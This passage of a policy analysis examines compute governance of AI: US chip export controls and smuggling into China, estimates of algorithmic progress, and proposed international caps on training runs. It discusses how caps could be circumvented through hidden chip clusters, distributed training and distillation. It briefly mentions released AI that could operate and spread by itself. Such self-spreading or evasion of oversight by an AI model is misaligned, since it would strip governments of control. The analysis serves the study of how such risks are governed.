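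The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. If they ran for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, around a fortieth of what the largest training runs had probably used by 2025.

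The threshold applies to the combined total of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the chips between linked buildings. The limits of the 1990s applied to individual machines and did much less to stop buyers from combining them. But a company could still rent a smaller amount from each of several unconnected operators, and the rule depends on what the exporter knows about the customers.

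Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. American companies with data centres in those countries are exempt. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) notes another exemption for systems that online retailers and social media companies use. It would spare some harmless uses, but chips that recommend videos can also train language models.

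### How much computing power China has

Two estimates by Epoch AI suggest that China has a small share of the world's AI compute. *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an analysis of customs and production data, which found that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner instead of location, and found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had fallen.

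The second figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks amounted to about 3% of the world total. Adding them brings the figure to about 8%, reasonably close to the first. Neither figure includes computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad, so both understate how much they could use.

China's domestic production is small too. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips, even though it plans much better processors. Epoch AI also estimates that a Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

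The controls may have kept China far behind the United States, but they did not keep its compute below the level needed to train a frontier model. If smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, the country had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s. A developer that used a twentieth of them for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is more than three times 10^26 FLOP, a level that the largest training runs had probably passed by then.

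The best Chinese models also seem much closer to American ones than the difference in hardware would suggest. The website *US vs China* cites a gap of 2.7 percentage points from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The earlier figure is a range and the later one is a single number, so they may not come from the same tests. Two models can also score nearly the same on a test that has become easy for both, even if one is much better at difficult work.

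A shortage of chips may hurt a company more when it serves customers than when it trains models. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue also depends on other factors, including what Chinese customers are willing to pay, but CSIS also judged that China's main shortage was in inference, the computing needed to run trained models.

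### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but warns that a count of operations is an incomplete measure.

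The researchers estimated this total in two ways. They first added up the chips in alleged cases of diversion from the legal supply chain, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's checks of its data centres found only about 86,000. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

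Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it for undetected smuggling. It assumed that journalists and the authorities detect about a quarter of the trade, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate was 530,000.

The second estimate started with the sellers in China, which the researchers assumed numbered 38 to 150 in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. They added an allowance for chips that buyers smuggled in without a dealer, and reached a median of 700,000.

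The two medians are close, but both depend on very uncertain guesses. Epoch AI thought that anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling becomes known, a range that could by itself change the first estimate eightfold. The second method closely follows CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank's study, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, or 10% of China's capacity for training AI. Because of this overlap, the similar results from Epoch AI and CNAS are weaker confirmation than they seem.

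Trade records offer more independent evidence. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of over $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons. Chinese government records give more detail about much smaller purchases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in about half a year through companies without proper credentials.

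Smugglers seem to respond quickly to changes in the rules. While the United States was blocking the H20 in 2025, smugglers reportedly brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months. Prices show that buyers could not get all the chips they wanted. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, around three times the price a year earlier. Servers with the newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

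### Whether the controls slowed China down

Nvidia's longtime chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed giving up the Chinese market, calling it "a disservice to our country" in April 2026 (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Critics of the controls also argue that they push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips, giving companies such as Huawei the money and experience to improve. Epoch AI's data on chip owners gives this argument some support, because Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of Chinese companies' compute.

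The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours the controls, disagrees. It argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand because the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. It also expects the Chinese government to create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells, for instance by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure.

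The production estimates strongly support the first reason. A protected market helps Huawei little if it can't increase output, and a ban on chips without a ban on equipment might have helped it much more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese chips have unreliable and poorly documented software. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, although they could use Chinese ones at a higher cost.

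The stockpile in Hong Kong is harder to interpret. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the stockpile Beijing was keeping out held nearly as much computing power as smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. This fits the Institute for Progress's prediction that China would favour its own chips even if it could buy American ones. But Beijing may have become cautious about American chips because the earlier controls showed that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Settling this would require an estimate of how fast China's chip industry would have grown without any controls, which the figures on output and market share can't provide.

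The controls have probably slowed the growth of China's computing power a great deal. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why buyers pay such high prices, or why ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are legal to export and have a combined list price of over $35 billion. There is much less evidence that the controls have slowed the improvement of China's best AI models. The controls have probably also given China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry, though the restrictions on chipmaking equipment have so far prevented that industry from replacing what China lost.

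### What the controls can show about a global limit

The export controls have never limited computing power inside the United States. The country restricts a rival and keeps any lead that results, so its willingness to enforce the controls is poor evidence that it would accept a limit on its own companies' computing power. China gets nothing in return for complying. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, and American investigators can't rely on help from the Chinese police. China might have a reason to help catch smugglers under an agreement that also limited the United States.

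The American government has struggled to maintain even this one-sided limit. Trump allowed H200 sales after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang. The government's 25% share of the $2.4 billion in sales would be about $600 million for a single quarter, so it also had a financial interest in the exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

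The Commerce Department also resisted putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, although four other agencies wanted to. The politics changed in November 2026, when Huang resigned after press reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. The government published the new rule within days. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A limit that can be loosened by one company's lobbying or tightened after a scandal may not last for the decades that some supporters of a compute cap want.

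A domestic cap would probably face even more pressure. The export controls cost Nvidia some of its foreign sales, but its American customers could buy the chips instead. A cap that applied to everyone would reduce total sales, and the cloud companies and AI developers that now benefit from weaker Chinese competitors would have reason to join Nvidia in opposing it.

If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, only about 3% of the world's AI compute was smuggled, despite weak enforcement and very high prices in China. Controls that leaked this little might be good enough for an agreement that aimed only to slow the largest developers. But that 3% was about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. Many scattered buyers seem to have shared it, but a government that collected that many chips in one place could equip a frontier project. Checks on where chips are might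 make this harder.

China's own restrictions may be the best evidence that a government can keep chips from companies that badly want them. Some H200s got in through intermediaries, but about 600,000 waited in Hong Kong even though Chinese internet companies wanted them and the United States had licensed their sale. A state has more power over its own ports and largest companies than a foreign government does, so a cap that each country enforced at home could work better than export controls have. However, China had a strong commercial reason to hold these chips back, because it wanted to leave room in the market for its own chip makers, and a global cap would require it to restrain those chip makers too.

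## How better software wears down a limit on hardware

Better software is probably part of why China's best AI models are so close to American ones despite the country's shortage of chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's o1 within months of o1's release, apparently with less training compute. Better software would weaken a limit on hardware in the same way in any country. How long the limit stays useful depends on how fast software improves, and the main published estimates range from about threefold a year to about sixtyfold.

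### Measuring the yearly gain

Let r be the factor by which the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year. If r is 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today will take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after. Researchers can't observe r directly, because developers have usually enlarged their training runs and improved their methods at the same time, and nobody tested, for example, how good a model trained with 2014 methods and 2023 compute would be.

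Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the two effects statistically in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded how accurately each predicted text. They fitted a formula in which a model makes fewer errors if it is larger, trained on more text or published later. The effect of the publication date implied that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, so r was about 2.7, which later authors usually round to 3. This estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

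Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 standard tests instead. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the benefit of using more of it, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, then r = e^(Δb/k). To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. One family of models gave a k of 0.20 and an r of about 4, while another gave 0.12 and about 20. Averaging k over three families gave an r of about 6, but the result evidently depends a great deal on a few of Meta's models.

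Aaron Scher used a more direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft treaty against superintelligence. For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, Scher found the least training compute anyone had used to reach it and measured how fast that record fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell about 2-fold a year at one score and about 30,000-fold a year at another. The median was 16-fold, and an average using weights Scher chose was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to an r of roughly 40.

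Anson Ho, who worked on both statistical studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and guessed that r was around 10 once post-training was included. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four older estimates into a figure of about 2.5, but is mainly about the compute needed to run a model.

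| Estimate | What has become cheaper | r | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training for a given accuracy in predicting text | 3 | 1.5 to 64, after a later update |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training for a given combined test score | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | The cheapest training run yet to reach a given test score | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
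| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training for a given capability | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running a model at a given level | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Several other estimates are close to 3. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts r at about 3.5, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post of February 2026, quotes a guess of 4 by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives about 3, but its estimate is based on what customers pay to use openly available models, so its agreement with the figures for training may be partly a coincidence.

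### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the gap arises because the researchers asked different questions. Scher measured how quickly other developers catch up after one reaches a new level of capability. By then, the others know that level is possible, may have learned how the first developer reached it, and can train on the first model's answers. It is much harder to measure how far the leading developer could advance without more compute, because the leader has no better model to copy.

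If governments want a cap to keep an existing capability out of the hands of small groups, the rate of catching up matters more. If they want it to stop anyone from going beyond today's best models, the rate at the frontier matters more, and that rate is probably lower.

The choice of test also affects the result. Critics of Scher's analysis pointed out that developers increasingly train models to score well on popular tests, and that newer models often use more compute for each answer, which offsets part of the saving in training. One critic still expected the least compute needed to reach a particular score to fall about 13-fold over the following year, close to Scher's figure of 20.

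The lower estimates have weaknesses too. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI concedes in its review that correcting this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower. A simpler comparison gives the middle of the range some support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the company's much older GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies an r between 2 and 5.

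Better software may have done little to improve some skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tests, the limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score kept rising. A cap might therefore hold back some abilities for years while others improved quickly, and a single value of r would not show this.

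### What a fixed cap allows after a few years

If a law caps training runs at C FLOP, then after t years it permits a model that would originally have taken C × r^t. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft treaty, this gives:

| r | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until the cap allows 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 years |
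| 10 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^29 | 2 years |
| 60 | 6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 7.8 × 10^32 | 1.1 years |

The largest training runs in 2025 used about 100 times as much compute as the cap would allow. If the cap had started then, the last column would show roughly how long a developer who obeyed the law would need to match that year's best models.

To keep the permitted capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP over the same period. The lower cap would be much harder to enforce. About 290 H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed can perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and three can perform 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors have some chance of finding 290 chips, but they would be much less likely to find three.

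The bottom row of the table is probably unrealistic, because it implies that software would become almost 800 million times more efficient in five years. Even an r of 10 is hard to believe over long periods. OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. In its review, Epoch AI finds such a large gain hard to explain by better algorithms alone, since the two designs are not very different. But even with r at 3, a cap would lose most of its effect within a few years unless governments kept tightening it.

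### Whether a cap would also slow the research

This calculation assumes that software would improve just as fast under a cap. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a cap might reduce r as well.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, tried to work out how many past improvements a cap would have prevented. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments reported in the original paper and noted how powerful the hardware was. The experiments for the transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any computation because they only made existing calculations run more efficiently,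 although testing them could require many chips at once.

About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half under a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. These limits are much stricter than a cap of 10^24 FLOP on each training run. Training GPT-2 took less than a hundredth of that amount, and a cap on each run would not restrict the number of smaller experiments.

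However, the experiments are getting larger. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the total used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might begin to slow research.

The study leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scales and work that companies kept secret, so these innovations took more computing power than it reports. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully and might look for different kinds of improvement. The study also counts every innovation equally. A cap that blocked half of them might have blocked much more or much less than half of the progress.

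Some evidence suggests that the most important advances need large experiments. A team at the University of Chicago, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Small experiments can also understate a method's value. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP but multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25. Someone limited to small experiments would see only the doubling, and might not think the method worth pursuing.

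The transformer seems to be a case of this kind. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various improvements. Most of these saved little computation, less than a factor of ten in total. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they aimed for greater accuracy. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, they attribute 88% of the gain they could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

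If they are right, much of what looks like steady progress in software came from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs. A cap would stop training runs from growing. Tadepalli calculates from this research that the improvements that work equally well at any scale amounted to only about 9% a year. At that rate, after five years a training run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve only what originally took 1.5 × 10^24, and a hundredfold gain would take about half a century.

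That figure is almost certainly too low for planning a cap. A new discovery as important as the transformer could bring a large gain even if nobody increased the size of training runs. The experiments behind the figure were also tiny, at no more than about 10^18 FLOP, so it depends on extrapolating their results about a hundred-thousand-fold. They also did not measure the effects of better data or post-training. Epoch AI suspects in its review that better data accounts for much of the recent progress, partly because models improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and a limit on chips would not stop that spending.

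A cap would probably slow software somewhat, then, especially if it also reduced the chips available for experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that even an ordinary slowdown in the growth of compute would make algorithmic improvements harder to find. But nobody has measured what happens to r when leading researchers are short of chips, so it would be unwise to rely on r falling to 9%.

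### If AI does the research

All these rates come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI took over that work, r could rise even if the number of chips stayed the same. Tadepalli modelled this and found that progress would keep accelerating only if two conditions held. The computing power needed to run AI would have to fall fast enough for the same chips to support a growing number of automated researchers. AI would also have to learn new research tasks fast enough to keep the remaining human work from limiting progress.

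Each condition holds if a ratio exceeds one. Efficiency has been growing by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and research staff by 0.86, so the first ratio is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. The second is about 3.45. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over the range of published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as a probability. The speed of efficiency gains contributes more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

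The model counts the chips needed to run automated researchers, but not the chips they would need for experiments and for training new models. Shortages of chips for these purposes could prevent the acceleration. In its review, Epoch AI leans towards thinking that they would. A cap on training runs would deliberately create a shortage of chips for training, but developers could still use all their other chips to run automated researchers.

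### Gaining capability without a large training run

A developer can also improve a model without exceeding a limit on training by letting it use more computation for each answer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. According to Epoch AI, the early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gained roughly as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. If r is 3, that equals about two years of progress.

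Using extra inference in place of training is expensive if millions of customers want long answers, but it may be cheap for someone with a single dangerous task. Scher cites research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A critic replied that the cost of inference still matters for the most valuable tasks that today's models can do. If a dangerous task needed a lot of inference, it might require a data centre big enough for inspectors to find.

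A cap on training compute could also miss further training of an existing model. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, some individual improvements in post-training have helped as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Yet Scher believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training in the vast majority of the models in the 2025 analysis. If a law counted each round of training separately, a developer could start with a model from before the cap and keep improving it without breaking the limit. Anyone could do the same with a model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are free to download.

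Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training may not continue to need so little compute, since companies have been devoting more to it. A cap that counted all the compute ever used to train a model would also cover much of it.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3% of the compute to train. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the original model, which helps explain why progress looks so fast in studies that include distilled models.

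Distillation mostly helps developers catch up. It can make an existing capability much cheaper, but it doesn't by itself show anyone how to build something better than the strongest model available. If every country adopted a cap before anyone had trained a dangerous model, there would be no such model to copy. If the cap came later, one powerful model could help many small developers get around it. Companies can restrict access to their best models, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI's employees, but they also want to sell those models' answers to the public.

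### How governments could lose the ability to act

Delaying a cap has a downside even if governments are not yet convinced that they need one, because so much depends on what already exists when the cap begins. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett (2026) asks what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later if they wanted to. The paper describes a hypothetical international ban on training runs above a set size, with large groups of chips in monitored data centres and restrictions on research that would weaken the ban.

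The paper groups the threats to such a system into four kinds. Governments could lose track of chips. Better methods could make the limit on training ineffective. Someone could build a catastrophically dangerous model before the rules took effect. Or restraint could become politically impossible if society came to depend on AI, companies gained too much influence, or the United States and China went to war.

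Barnett lists 15 possible developments and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. Five are almost impossible to reverse, and all of them concern software: continued algorithmic progress, new methods that include greater use of inference, the creation of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of AI that can operate and spread by itself. Widespread, untracked chips would be difficult to deal with, but governments could at least try to collect them. Barnett treats the two obstacles that the objection from incentives emphasises most, the influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections, as reversible. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind if it becomes frightened. Algorithmic progress is harder to reverse because no government can make researchers everywhere forget a better way to train models.

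Once a dangerous model exists, control becomes much harder, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but running it takes only a small cluster. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Even if a government deleted every copy, it would currently have no way to prove this to a suspicious rival. Barnett therefore thinks that restraint has to begin before anyone trains such a model, and that it should also cover models that are harmless in themselves but could do the research needed to build a dangerous one.

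The paper also concludes that limits on hardware would last no more than a few months without some limits on research. How long they would last depends on r. After six months, a cap would allow 1.7 times as much as at first if r were 3, and almost 8 times as much if r were 60, so "a few months" looks too pessimistic at the lower rate. Barnett suggests that governments could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly, which might be practical because relatively few people can advance the frontier today. Monitoring them would achieve much less once AI could do the same research.

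Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell in advance that a model will be able to automate AI research. Barnett therefore recommends acting early. Governments would record where chips are, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor data centres, require companies to report what their models can do, and begin talks between the United States and China. Barnett argues that these preparations would cost relatively little and would not themselves stop AI development.

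The same ignorance means governments may have more time than the paper suggests, particularly if most gains in software depend on larger training runs. They would then have built a register of chips some years before they needed it, which would be a fairly minor mistake. Restricting research would be a more serious step, because it could hold back useful work and would require governments to decide which ideas are too dangerous to pursue. The paper leaves the exact scope of those restrictions open, although its plan depends on them more the faster software improves.

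## Caps on training runs and whether they can be enforced

Most plans to cap AI training runs depend on the fact that governments can count chips far more easily than they can track ideas. They also depend on the fact that few factories make the chips and a forbidden run would need many of them.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

In 2012 the essayist Gwern Branwen asked in *Slowing Moore's Law* whether governments could slow the progress of computing if they had good reason to. Moore's law is the long-running tendency for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Branwen compared the industry to a bow tie because many materials and skills go into a small number of factories, which make chips for countless uses. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. Twenty companies could make one old generation of chips, but only five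 could make the newest.

The cost of a factory explains much of this. A leading one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was preparing one at more than $26 billion, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Branwen expected critics to reply that regulation would scatter production among smaller factories, but he argued that their chips would be so expensive that this would itself slow progress. He did not argue that governments should do any of this. He thought the case for doing so would have to be very strong, because slower economic growth prolongs poverty, which kills people.

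The most advanced part of the industry is even more concentrated today. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, notes that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make the generation that most AI chips use. The Dutch company ASML builds all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. China's supply chain is the main exception, though its output is still small.

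Supporters of limits on compute usually give four reasons for limiting it rather than data, algorithms or finished models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the first three. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is also quantifiable, because engineers can count operations. The fourth reason is that a few companies control the supply of chips. If they didn't, refusing to sell would achieve little. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last, because China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign chips. Losing it would matter less if an agreement also covered Chinese factories.

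The simplest way to use this concentration would be to stop making AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes such a moratorium. Rival states could check it with satellite images and electricity records, without needing to know what any chip was computing. But existing chips would stay in use, so the moratorium would be less effective with each year of production before it began. The paper cites a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. A moratorium would also deprive hospitals and weather forecasters of new AI chips, which is why the draft treaty lets production continue under supervision.

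### A cap of 10^24 FLOP

The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would see the code and data, and check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval, and people could keep using existing models.

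The main cap is deliberately low. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the cap allows, and a run at the limit would cost only around a million dollars. The institute did not think the frontier models of the time were dangerous enough to need such a ban. It would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can be sure what a model can do until after training, and nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. This supports a cautious limit if the danger is real, which many critics doubt, but it doesn't establish how low the limit should be.

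To enforce the cap, governments would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but they would be monitored. Owners of smaller groups would move their chips into supervised buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed. Since many of those chips come from Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state, the draft suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

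The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training and let governments interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. It estimates that about 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

The paper proposing the draft agreement lists many of its weaknesses, including the lack of political will for it. The agreement would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. It also leaves the chips in existence, so a country that broke the agreement could begin a large run before others had time to respond. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

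Another weakness in the inspection rules is that either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. A government that suspects a hidden site can request a "challenge inspection", and the host must open the site within 24 hours once the agreement's executive council approves the request. But approval must be unanimous, and the two countries are the council's first members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this veto by letting each country use its own satellites and intelligence services, and by forbidding the other to interfere with them.

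### How long a forbidden run would take

Anyone trying to break the cap in secret would have to use either many chips briefly or a few for a long time. At 40% of its maximum speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 chips about a month, or 16 chips about five years. MIRI assumes 8-bit numbers and half the maximum speed, which gives a faster rate of about 10^15 operations per second per chip.

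| Number of H100s | Time at 4 × 10^14 per second | Time on MIRI's assumptions | MIRI's view of how hard they are to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 4 months | Perhaps difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Probably not reliably detectable |

A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 600 average American households. Many ordinary commercial buildings use that much. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, far too little to show up in a satellite image.

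The limit of 16 chips works mainly by making cheating slow. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a hidden group of chips has a 5% chance each month of being discovered through a whistleblower, a sales record or an inspection. A run that lasts a month will probably succeed, but the chance of discovery rises to 71% over two years and 95% over five. If the monthly chance is only 1%, it is 21% over two years and 45% over five.

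Missing some groups of 1,000 chips need not be a disaster, because the cap is well below the frontier, which leaves a large gap between the computing power someone can hide and what a frontier model needs. Matching a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 1,000 hidden H100s almost eight years. It would take 10,000 about nine and a half months, but according to the draft, intelligence services can probably find a site of that size. The gap narrows as algorithms improve.

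A developer might also spread one run across many small sites. The draft counts chips working together on a job as a single group, wherever they are, and restricts research into this kind of training. But Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training. If it can, inspectors will no longer have a large building to look for, which is one of the clearest signs of a large run.

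### A higher cap, with a limit on running models

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes much higher limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would ban AI systems that use more than 10^27 FLOP in total to produce their output, or that run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Companies would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

The cap on total compute is a thousand times MIRI's. 100,000 H100s running at the speed in the example would take about nine and a half months to reach it, so very few companies could break it and hardly any could hide the attempt. But the cap would also have allowed runs of 10^26 FLOP. If training runs grow fivefold a year, they go from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP in less than 18 months.

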